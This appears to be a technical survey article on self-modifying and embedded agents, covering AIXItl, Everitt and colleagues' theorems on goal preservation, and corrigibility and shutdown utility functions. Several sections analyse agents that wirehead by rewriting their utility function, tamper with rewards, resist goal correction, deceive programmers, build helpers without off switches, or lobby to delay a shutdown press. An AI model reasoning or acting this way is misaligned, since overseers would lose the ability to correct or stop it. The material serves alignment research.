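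The obvious fix is to let AIXItl's output write to all of Rob's registers. Soares replied that the resulting agent is AIXItl only until its first action. The guarantees for AIXItl, such as that its model of the environment becomes more accurate with more input, depend on it calculating its actions the same way in every cycle. If it overwrites its program in the first cycle, they no longer apply in the second, and the new program may not even have a model of the environment. The agent might still perform well without the guarantees, and Soares left open whether someone could train a version of it to win.

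One reader expected AIXItl to perform very badly. Any program it writes into its registers before learning what they do will almost certainly be useless, and it won't get a second attempt. The scripted robot avoids this because its programmer knew the rules. According to this reader, every agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its world has the same problem, unless self-modification is so difficult that the agent can't ruin itself before learning to be careful.

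Another reader proposed a safer connection:

1. Give AIXItl the current contents of Rob's registers as its percept.
2. Treat its output as a new program.
3. Save a backup of the current contents.
4. Run the new program, and restore the backup when it ends.

The new program must be written in a language in which every program eventually stops, and it must not be able to touch the backup. AIXItl then remains AIXItl, because each of its actions is a program that finishes before the next percept arrives. In theory, this is enough to win the Precommitment game. Omega checks only the first eight registers and lets register 7 start any other code, so the backup can go in register 8 or later. A machine that runs AIXItl can therefore rewrite itself temporarily without giving up the guarantees.

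The same reader admitted that this doesn't solve every problem. AIXItl still doesn't understand that it can die, something in the environment might damage the backup, and a stricter Omega could make demands about the registers that store the backup. In HeatingUp, AIXItl would also have to run at full power to choose the program that keeps Rob cool.

Some readers thought that training could teach AIXI about its own modification, since its hypotheses include worlds where another program's output replaces its own from some moment on. If AIXI gave such a world enough weight, it could prepare that successor. Others replied that the successor would have to be computable and so could not be AIXI itself. AIXI would also have to find the hypothesis likely before its first modification, when it has no observations of what happens afterwards. It may destroy itself if it experiments, so those who favored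 training suggested a guardian to protect it while it learns.

A related argument from AIXI's formula is that AIXItl would not pay a penny to protect a memory chip from a cosmic ray, even if it had learned that the chip's contents always match its own calculations. The formula assumes that AIXItl will go on choosing the best action in every later cycle, whatever happens to the chip. This argument doesn't matter for the Precommitment game as Soares set it up, where training can change AIXItl's predictions but can't give it control of another register.

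### A world that computes the agent

Shane Legg's measure of intelligence doesn't directly apply to a robot whose memory others can read, because it assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. Legg used the theory of AIXI to define the measure, which scores an agent by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI has the highest score, so one could judge a robot by how close it comes to AIXI without anyone needing to build AIXI, but the comparison would be with an agent that watches and acts from outside the world.

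Orseau and Ring proposed a measure for agents that are part of their environment, and Soares said that MIRI preferred models of this kind for studying self-modification. They developed it in stages. They began with an agent that chooses its next policy along with its next action, as the robot in Everitt and colleagues' later model does. In the next stage, *space embedding*, the agent only proposes a policy, and the world determines which policy it actually gets. An outside computer with unlimited power still runs the policy. In the final stage, *space-time embedding*, the world runs the policy too, so the agent has only as much computing power as its surroundings provide. The optimal agent is

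$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),$$

where the value of a sequence is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\pi_t$ | The contents of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, including its code and memory |
| $\pi_{<t}$ and $\pi_{1:t}$ | The sequence of these contents before step *t*, and up to and including step *t* |
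| $\rho$ | The world, or an estimate of it, as the probability that the earlier contents lead to $\pi_t$ |
| $u$ | The utility of a sequence, between 0 and 1 |
| $\gamma_t$ | The weight of step *t*; all the weights add up to 1 |
| $V$ | The expected weighted utility from this point on |
| $\Pi$ and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ | All possible contents, and those with at most $\tilde l$ bits |
| $\pi^*$ | The best initial contents |

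The length limit applies only to the initial program and represents the most code its programmers are willing to write. After that, the agent can grow as large as the world allows.

Orseau and Ring describe a square of cells in the Game of Life whose utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may hit the heart and destroy it. Suppose that only the next two steps count, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An initial program that gives the heart a 0.9 chance of surviving each step then has a value of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.864, while one that gives it a 0.5 chance has a value of 0.4.

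AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every action, whereas Orseau and Ring's takes only one, over the initial program. Everything after that depends on what the world does with the program. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whatever sets the initial program, such as its programmers, who are also part of the world, makes a genuine choice.

The formula handles the Precommitment game without special treatment for self-modification, because it treats Rob's rewriting of its registers like any other change in the world. Suppose ρ is Botworld's rules, *u* is the player's score divided by 100, and all the weight is on the final state. Then the scripted robot has a value of 1, while an AIXItl that controls only its output register has a value of at most 0.01.

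Orseau and Ring admitted that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ, the universe in which people would have to build such an agent. Even if ρ were known, the formula would define the best initial program but give no practical way to find it. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions must also account for the calculation, which is itself an event in the world. The formula avoids this difficulty by evaluating each program from outside. The best program will reason about itself as well as is useful, but the formula doesn't show how.

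It is also unclear what the agent is. Once the initial program starts to interact with its surroundings, the boundary between them may blur or disappear, and π at later steps may cover the whole world. Orseau and Ring ask whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or its weights, and leave the question open. This matters for goal stability because, as they note, the best program need not contain the utility function *u*, which, like a Botworld score, measures results from outside the agent.

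### A formal test of AIXI's failure

Theorists continued to assume that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but Cole Wyeth could find no solid formal proof of this. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Hutter studied the most direct way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world. Ordinary AIXI predicts percepts and treats its actions as free inputs. Their variant, *joint AIXI*, predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, as if the same laws produced both.

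Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses, H and K. Under H, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and pressing it brings a reward. Under K, the agent presses the button with probability 0.1, and pressing it brings no reward. When joint AIXI considers pressing the button, it raises the probability of H to 0.9 and so expects the reward with the same probability. Ordinary AIXI leaves both hypotheses at 0.5.

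Wyeth and Hutter then tested joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments, where the reward always equals the agent's last action, 0 or 1. They proved that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the complete record of rewards shrinks to zero as the record grows. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever actions it takes, because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses and keeps a fixed share of the weight.

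A small correction, rescaling joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, removes much of the problem. They can add up to less because some of the programs it considers may never produce another symbol. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that rescaling makes joint AIXI's predictions reliable in every deterministic environment it considers, even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

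The failure result also depends on an adversary picking the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce a sequence that makes it fail, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents joint AIXI as an illustration of what can go wrong rather than a proposed solution, partly because joint AIXI is probably too hard to compute for its own behaviour to be among the possibilities it considers.

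These results support only part of what Soares argued in 2014. He warned that changing AIXI to account for its place in the world could remove the properties that make it useful, and one of those properties no longer holds in its original form for joint AIXI. But the theorems are about prediction and don't cover an agent that changes its own code or a neighbour that reads that code, so they neither confirm nor refute the argument from the Precommitment game. Joint AIXI would lose that game for the same reason as AIXItl, because predicting its own actions doesn't give it access to any more registers.

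Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI, the version with an oracle for questions about programs, is a better approach. It includes its own behaviour among the possibilities it considers, so it has no reason to treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them. A program can also approximate one such oracle ever more closely, so there is an algorithm for reflective AIXI that gives a provisional answer whenever it is stopped. However, Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how reflective AIXI would treat improvements to itself, because its computing power is unlimited. It has no need for a faster program, and the model gives it no way to stay cool in HeatingUp by computing less.

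## Theorems on whether an agent keeps its goal

Under Botworld's rules, a robot that can rewrite its registers to win the Precommitment game can also write itself a different goal. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that nearly all self-improving systems can be expected to protect their utility functions from such changes, unless their designers take steps to prevent that protection.

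### Omohundro's argument

An agent deciding whether to change its goal can judge the change only by its present goal. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk Omohundro gave in March 2008, describes an agent that loves books and meets an arsonist. If the agent adopted the arsonist's goal, it would spend the future burning books. It would then be content with that, but it makes the decision while it still loves books, and by that standard the result is terrible, so it refuses.

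Omohundro also expected such agents to make their goals explicit. Programmers may leave a goal implicit in an algorithm, but later versions of the agent will edit that algorithm, and they can preserve the goal only if they can tell what it is. He doubted that designers could avoid the issue by making an agent averse to changing its own code. The agent could build a second agent to run the changed program, so a ban on self-modification would have to cover every kind of successor.

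Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero would do best by overwriting it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use. In the third case, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent commits itself to retaliation by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing the result to its rivals, who then leave it alone. Omohundro considered these cases odd, but the third could arise wherever agents can read one another's code.

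### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues express the argument mathematically. In the model described earlier, each action also sets the policy for the next step. They add a second version in which the action instead sets the next utility function, and the agent then follows the best policy for that function.

To choose an action, an agent adds the utility of the next step to the discounted value of everything after it. An agent that can change itself has to settle two further points, namely which utility function to use for the future and which policy to expect there. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that settle them differently:

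$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\pi}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & Q_t^{\pi}(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi}(h')\right]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & Q_t(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *t* is the present step and *k* is the step under consideration. The history before step *k* is *h*, and *h′* is *h* with the action *a*ₖ and the resulting percept added. *Q* is the value of an action, *V* is the value of a history if a given policy acts from there, and 𝔼 averages over the percepts that the agent thinks possible.

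The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes that its present policy will choose its later actions even if it modifies itself. AIXI's formula contains the same assumption, and Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed with a Cartesian boundary are typically ignorant. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it accounts for how its actions change the policy that will choose later ones.

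### A chess player with a bug to exploit

In an example from the same paper, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Its utility function returns the reward it receives. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace this function with one that always returns 1.

For example, suppose each step is a whole game, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the agent can play a game and use the bug in the same step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the most any agent can score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent wins 60% of its games, so it expects to score 6 if it keeps playing as before. After the rewrite, it rates all moves as equally good, so it plays carelessly and wins only 10% of its games.

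| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change, the realistic agent refuses, and the ignorant agent has no preference. The change is worth 1.5 by the original function in all three cases, but only the realistic agent calculates that figure.

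Theorem 14 generalizes the first row. A policy that installs the constant function at every step makes every term of the sum equal to 1, so its hedonistic value is the maximum, 1/(1 − γ), and the policy is optimal whatever goal the agent started with. The result still holds if the hedonistic agent correctly foresees how its later policy will act. Everitt and colleagues worry most about what such an agent does next, since it may care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. It may also be indifferent to being switched off, and they leave open when to expect each outcome.

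Theorem 15 covers the ignorant agent, which assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. Suppose two policies differ only in how the agent modifies itself after one particular history. The modification affects neither the next percept nor that percept's utility, so the agent calculates the same value for both policies. It may therefore install either a good successor or a broken one, just as a rover might drive into a rock without expecting any harm to its computer.

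Theorem 16 is the positive result. If the first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then at every later step the policy in charge picks an action exactly as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have picked:

$$Q_1\bigl(h\,\pi_t(h)\bigr)=Q_1\bigl(h\,\pi_1(h)\bigr).$$

The proof starts with the first action, which is optimal by assumption and names the policy for the second step. Suppose that policy would choose badly after some percept. The agent could then have made the same chess move but named its original policy instead. This would have left the probabilities of the percepts unchanged, and each percept has some chance of occurring, so the expected score would have been higher. That contradicts the assumption that the first action was optimal, so the second policy must choose well after every percept. The same reasoning applies to each later policy.

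Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that a realistic agent performs well by its first utility function, because they define the value it maximizes in terms of that function. The theorem also shows that none of the agent's later policies can perform badly by that function.

Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012, that such an agent has at least one optimal policy under which it never modifies itself. The ignorant agent has one too, since it scores 6 if it leaves itself alone and can't score higher. But it might still wreck itself, because that also scores 6. Hibbard excluded this by assuming that an agent modifies itself only when it strictly gains from it. Theorem 16 doesn't need that assumption, because a realistic agent's best options are all harmless, however it breaks ties between them.

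The theorem guarantees that the agent will serve its first goal as well as before, but not that its stored utility function will stay the same. The chess player might halve every number in that function, since the same moves would remain best, or install a program that finds the same moves in another way.

### What a realistic agent may still do

The guarantee holds only along the path that the agent actually takes. Suppose the chess player always opens with its king's pawn. It could install a successor that plays absurdly after opening with the queen's pawn, because it never expects to be in such a game. If someone else then opened with the queen's pawn for it, the theorem would not rule out the absurd play.

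The chess player may also cheat without changing its goal. Its utility function counts rewards, so it could alter the chess program to send a reward of 1 for every move. Omohundro discussed a similar robot, which counts its wins in a register and can increase the count directly. His remedy was to define utility by what should happen in the world. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau suggested making the agent seek knowledge instead. Such an agent can't fool itself by planting information, because it already knows what it planted. He thought this might be the only non-trivial goal with that property. Seeking knowledge would not help a hedonistic agent, since by Theorem 14 even a hedonistic knowledge seeker would replace its utility function with the constant one.

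Keeping the first goal can be a fault. Some designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns what people value. A realistic agent would rather switch off this learning, because otherwise its later self would pursue a different goal. It might also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions, if those actions lower its expected score. And it will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) infers from these theorems and from later work on reward tampering that an agent has an incentive to alter the people who enforce its goal. The 2016 theorems can't support this conclusion, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function.

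### A world that reads the code

Theorem 16 requires an agent that foresees the effects of its edits, judges them by its present goal and optimizes perfectly. It also requires modification-independence, which Everitt and colleagues describe as mainly a technical assumption that is reasonable if the agent's internals have some protection. In Botworld, the only protection for an agent's internals is a few shields.

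The proof uses the assumption when it swaps one successor for another and leaves the percepts unchanged. In the Precommitment game, that swap changes what happens. If Rob puts his old program back before the inspection, Omega keeps its cargo. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a world with code inspection, though this alone doesn't show that an agent there would give up its goal.

Shulman's exception does show it, as in this example. Robot A expects to store 10 boxes. A thief will take 4 of them unless it reads in A's code that A would hunt it down. The hunt would cost A another 2 boxes and recover nothing, so A would not hunt if it cared only about collecting boxes. The thief knows this and steals, leaving A with 6. Now suppose A adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets the thief read it. The thief stays away 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time it steals, A hunts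 it, and A is left with 4. A therefore expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7 boxes.

A realistic box collector would therefore rewrite its goal, because the new goal brings in more boxes in expectation. When the thief steals anyway, the new A hunts it and ends up with 4 boxes, where the old A would have settled for 6. The equation in Theorem 16 is false in that case. A had perfect foresight and judged by its present goal throughout, and the equation fails only because the thief can read code.

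In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) had already studied agents modelled on AIXI in worlds that can read the agents' code. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and asked whether each would accept what they called the Simpleton Gambit. The gambit, described in LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it makes itself incapable of anything except some default action, and a utility maximizer accepts it.

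Suppose someone offers the chess player a reward of 1 in every future game if it becomes a simpleton. Playing on is worth 6, and accepting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. Now suppose the offer may be a trick, in which case the simpleton gets nothing. If the agent thinks the offer is genuine with probability *q*, accepting is worth 0.6 + 9*q*, which is more than 6 when *q* is above 0.6. A genuine offer satisfies the agent's original goal almost completely, but afterwards no agent pursues that goal. If the offer is a trick, the simpleton can't undo the mistake.

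In the companion paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave the same four kinds of agent a device that lets them control their own inputs. The device undermined the goals of all but the knowledge seeker. They then let the world write to the agent's program as well as read it, which meant the agent could die. Under this change, the reward seeker behaved like an agent whose task is to survive. Everitt and colleagues leave out changes that the world makes to the agent and refer readers to Orseau and Ring's 2012 model of embedded agents for that case.

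### Small errors, handed on

No real agent optimizes perfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) proved that an agent that optimizes almost perfectly does not necessarily keep its goal almost perfectly.

They keep the model of Everitt and colleagues, including modification-independence, and study an *ε-optimizer*, an agent whose choices are never worth more than ε less than the best available. A non-modifying agent of this kind is within ε of the best in any situation it meets. A self-modifying one starts within ε, but after *t* steps the expected loss from then on can be as large as

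$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The reason is that the agent discounts future losses. At the first step, it counts a loss of δ at step *t* as a loss of only γ^(*t*−1)δ. It can therefore tolerate any future loss whose discounted value is less than ε, even a disaster if it is far enough away.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit grows as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
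|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, the whole value of the future |

Losses close to this limit can occur. Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With these numbers, the first 66 policies take a good action worth 1, and every policy from the 67th on takes a bad action worth 0. Discounted to the start, the lost value is 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096, so the first policy counts as an ε-optimizer. Heavier discounting brings the collapse forward. With γ = 0.5, the limit reaches the whole value of the future at the ninth step.

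Self-modification causes harm here by replacing a policy that is nearly optimal in every situation with one that isn't. If the agent's policy had to be nearly optimal only as judged at the first step, an agent that never changes its policy could fail in the same way, because a single policy can include the rule "play well for 66 steps and badly ever after". The contrast between self-modifying and fixed agents therefore depends on requiring the fixed agent to be nearly optimal in every situation, as Tětek and colleagues do when they explain their definition.

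The table's limit also applies to the average loss over histories, so the loss in a particular history can be much larger. Suppose one percept has a probability of 0.001. An agent may install a successor that does nothing useful after that percept, and lose 9 of its 10 points if the percept occurs. The expected loss is 0.009, which is within the allowed error.

Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers care that little about step 67, they have lost less than 0.01 of what they wanted. But they may use a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, in which case they will care about step 67 when it comes.

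An agent may optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs about the world. These errors of knowledge, by contrast, don't build up, because by Theorem 16 the agent's successors serve the wrong utility function as well as it did. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 points out of 10. The bound includes a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate its own plan and underrate the best one. If its beliefs are off by 0.01 at each step, it loses at most about 1.65 points, because mistakes about what comes next compound within a single forecast.

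Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents of this kind. That is fair insofar as the loss doesn't grow, but a stable agent can still lose a great deal from the start. By their formula for an agent that discounts too heavily, one that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99 can lose about 87 points out of a possible 100. It could do so, for instance, by taking a reward in each of the first few steps when waiting would have brought one in every step after that.

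These results all describe worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate exponentially, and they assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. In their model, an agent that knows it is imperfect wouldn't necessarily do better, because its reasoning about its errors is subject to the same errors.

Setting ε to zero gives a shorter proof of Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem then holds only "almost surely", with possible exceptions of probability zero, and that counterexamples to the stronger version are easy to find. But both papers assume a finite set of percepts, each with positive probability, so every finite history that the agent's choices allow also has positive probability and there are no such exceptions. A counterexample would need a percept that the agent considers impossible.

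### Foresight, learning and later theorems

Everitt and colleagues suggested that the next assumption to relax is that the agent knows exactly which actions will change it and how. A real agent would have to learn this. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, had proposed agents that learn a model of their own calculations of future value, mainly to stop them from corrupting the source of their rewards. But a learned model can be wrong, and an agent that misjudges what an edit will do to it is in the same position as the ignorant agent for that edit.

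An agent can also lose the ability to learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a conflict that Wang and colleagues identified in 2025 between edits that improve an agent's performance and the conditions it needs for learning. For example, an agent might enlarge the set of hypotheses it can represent. It would then fit its past experience better, but a limited number of corrections might no longer be enough to determine how it behaves in new cases. Everitt and colleagues had described an agent that deliberately turns off its learning to protect its goal, whereas here the agent loses the ability to learn as a side effect of edits meant to improve its performance.

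*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) considers a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version. It proves that, under mild conditions, no algorithm can tell in advance, for every program, whether a given property will survive the change. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

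One of the paper's examples concerns programs that answer on every input. The rule changes each program so that it can answer only on the input 0. A program that always answered therefore loses the property, but one that never answered didn't have it in the first place. No algorithm can always tell these two kinds of program apart, so none can always decide whether the rule removes the property. The paper also claims that this remains undecidable even when the present program is known to have the property. Its own example contradicts this, because anyone who knows that the present program always answers also knows that the next version won't.

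The stronger claim is true for some other rules. Suppose the next version runs the present version on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it outputs a zero. Even if the present version always produces an output, no algorithm can determine in every case whether that search will end. This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, which covers only a particular class of agents. The paper cautions that undecidability doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe. A checker could still correctly approve some programs and give no verdict on the rest.

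Theorem 16 also depends on a fixed standard, the first utility function, by which every later policy is measured. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that any modification needs a standard outside itself, and examines what happens when an agent can modify that standard too. He represents an agent's updating, its ability to tell things apart and its description of itself as operators in an algebra. The fixed standard consists of whatever commutes with updating, meaning that applying it before or after an update gives the same result. Perrier concludes that the usual account of self-reference collapses once the agent can modify this part as well. His conclusion concerns whether "the same agent" still has a meaning, and he doesn't estimate how any particular agent would behave.

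*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any *basic* goal, meaning one that places no value on the agent's continuing to hold it, can be transformed so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates to its goal. In the model, each ordinary action comes in two forms, one of which allows updates. The best policy for the transformed goal makes the same ordinary choices as the best policy for the original, but always in the form that allows updates. Performance is preserved only if the world treats an agent with the transformed goal exactly as it would treat one with the original, apart from the chance that the goal survives. Another agent that reads the goal and responds to it would violate this condition, just as the thief violates modification-independence.

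## Copies, outside rewriting and jointly built successors

Theorem 16 applies to a single agent whose policies install one another in sequence. But a robot in a warehouse or in Botworld may copy itself and continue in two bodies, a neighbour may rewrite it, or it may join other robots in building a successor that has to serve them all.

### A copy that wants the same item

Suppose robot A's goal is "the total value of the items I hold at the end". A builds an exact copy, C, and one item worth 100 dollars lies on their square. Although their programs are identical, A's utility function gives 100 if A ends up with the item and 0 if C does, while C's reverses these values.

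Such a goal is *indexical*, meaning it refers to its holder, much as the word "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. It is a function *u*(*w*, *i*) of the world *w* and the robot *i* evaluating it. A copy of the program has the same *u* but a different *i*.

If A's situation is indistinguishable from C's, the two robots make the same choice. Under Botworld's rules, if both reach for the same item in the same step, neither gets it, so they may keep reaching until the game ends. If they attack each other instead, both are destroyed.

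Botworld scores a player by adding up the items in the player's home squares, whichever robot holds them. If A and C both had that score as their goal, they would agree about every outcome. They might still both reach for the item, since a shared goal doesn't settle which of them should take it. A can prevent this by storing a 1 in its own spare register and a 2 in C's, with a rule that the robot with the lower number goes first. Selfish robots could have the same rule, but C would then gain by destroying A and taking the item.

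| Goal in both programs | A's utility if C gets the item | C's utility if C gets the item |
|---|---|---|
| The items I hold | 0 | 100 |
| The items robot A holds | 0 | 0 |
| The items robots hold in the home square | 100 | 100 |

With the goal in the middle row, C would bring the item to A. A reply to *Where do selfish values come from?*, a forum post about the design of selfish agents, made a similar point, that any agent can have the goal of caring about one particular individual's welfare, even if the agent isn't that individual. The discussion also compared an indexical goal to a file offset that is counted from the current position, and so points somewhere else when that position changes.

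Writing "robot A" into a program is harder than it looks, because C has all the same contents, so nothing inside A can single it out. The description would have to use A's position or past, such as "the robot that stood in the home square at step 1". It would also have to specify whether a robot rebuilt from A's parts is still A.

### Whether to change the goal before copying

Suppose an agent that cares only about its own pleasure is about to be duplicated. One of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, the agent thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, so it expects ½ × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives and ½ × 1 = ½ if the chooser keeps. But once the chooser exists, it gets 1 unit by keeping and nothing by giving, so it keeps. The agent can foresee this, and it would do better to change its goal before being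 duplicated, perhaps to the pleasure of both copies. Such an agent is therefore not reflectively consistent.

This calculation assumes that the agent regards both copies as its future. In Botworld, the builder stays where it is and the new robot appears beside it, so A may expect to remain A. In that case, A has no reason to share with C or to write "the items I hold" into C's registers. It would rather write "the items robot A holds", so that C works for A. On either view, A does better by building something other than an exact copy.

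Some forum readers disliked the talk of self-modification. One argued that assuming an agent can rewrite itself means assuming it can decide never to defect against itself and make the decision stick, which sounded much less plausible. That is a fair complaint about people, who have no experience of editing their values. But a Botworld robot that overwrites its registers no longer has its old program to return to.

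Another reader wondered whether the later copies might be right to keep the pleasure, since they know more than the original did. The reply was that this extra knowledge didn't cause their change in preference, because the original already knew that one copy would choose and what that copy would want. People may find such cases confusing because they evolved without mind copying and mostly value the experiences they expect to have.

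*Where do selfish values come from?* distinguishes three designs for a selfish agent. One computes its utility from its own perceptions, and another starts out caring about everyone but stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. Neither is reflectively consistent. The third has a fixed description of one individual in its utility function, as in the middle row of the table. The post suggests that agents of the other two kinds might turn themselves into this third kind, which would fix their selfishness in a form that survives copying.

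Another approach is to change how agents decide and leave their goals alone. Armstrong (2011) proposed Anthropic Decision Theory for problems that involve copies and similar agents. It relies on what he calls self-confirming linkings, which are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related. For example, two copies that expect to make the same choice can see that attacking each other would leave both dismantled. Armstrong claims that agents who follow the theory make certain gains, but not that it is the ideal decision theory. A and C could both follow it and still want different outcomes.

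### Why an agent resists rewriting

If robot A is about to load a box-collecting program into robot B, which collects stones, Omohundro's argument implies that B will resist. *Preference stability* adds that an agent follows this reasoning only if it understands how its code affects the world. A simple robot with no model of its own program wouldn't defend it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues apply the argument to an agent's own programmers in *Corrigibility* (2015). If the programmers meant to give the agent the utility function *U\** but gave it *U* by mistake, the agent may be intelligent enough to understand the mistake and still have no reason to accept a correction. It may even have a reason to make the programmers believe they wanted *U*.

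Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and it must not deceive or manipulate them. It should tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems, so it may create other agents only if they are corrigible too. Demski and colleagues argue more generally that safeguards are of little use if the agent later has a motive to remove them.

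### Passing on the off switch

A rule such as "this robot stops when someone presses its button" applies only to that robot, so robot A can obey it and still build a helper with no button. Suppose A would collect 100 boxes if nobody stopped it, but there is an even chance that its programmers will stop it before it starts. A helper that could do the whole job alone would raise the expected total from 50 to 100. If A cares only about boxes, it has a strong reason to build the helper.

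An exact copy of A would be easier to control than the helper. In the copy's program, "this robot" refers to the copy, so the copy stops when someone presses its button. The change of reference that makes two copies compete for an item is harmless here. But the rule gives A no reason to build an exact copy instead of the helper. A would have a reason only if its goal covered the behaviour of the robots it builds.

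Adding a penalty for building agents without shutdown buttons is an obvious remedy, which Soares and colleagues reject. An agent that still gains from escaping correction would look for something that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They wanted a utility function that creates no such incentive in the first place, and they set out five conditions for it:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
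2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds successors and subagents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes its normal utility function.

The car factory simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) shows why the second and third conditions conflict. An agent runs the factory and gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If it doesn't interfere, people press a button after six steps, and each petrol car built after that reduces its reward by 2. In any step, the agent can build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press. It lobbies for a later one, and if each round of lobbying delays the press by at least one and a half steps, people never press the button during the factory's 25-step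 life.

Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 removes the incentive, because the agent then earns as much after the press as before. At 2.5, the agent starts lobbying for an earlier press. The balance has to be exact, and designers can't know the right figure in advance for a complicated world.

A technique of Armstrong's has the agent calculate the balance itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, *U*<sub>N</sub> is the normal utility function and *U*<sub>S</sub> is one that rewards safe shutdown. After a first action *a*, the agent's utility is *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*) if someone does, where

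$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The correction *f* makes a press and no press equally good in expectation, so the agent won't give up anything to change the probability of a press. But the same correction means it won't give up anything to have successors that stop.

Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machines halt when someone presses the button, but this takes a little extra time. The numbers below are illustrative.

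| | Machines that halt | Machines that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility, if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility, if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction *f* | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total, if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

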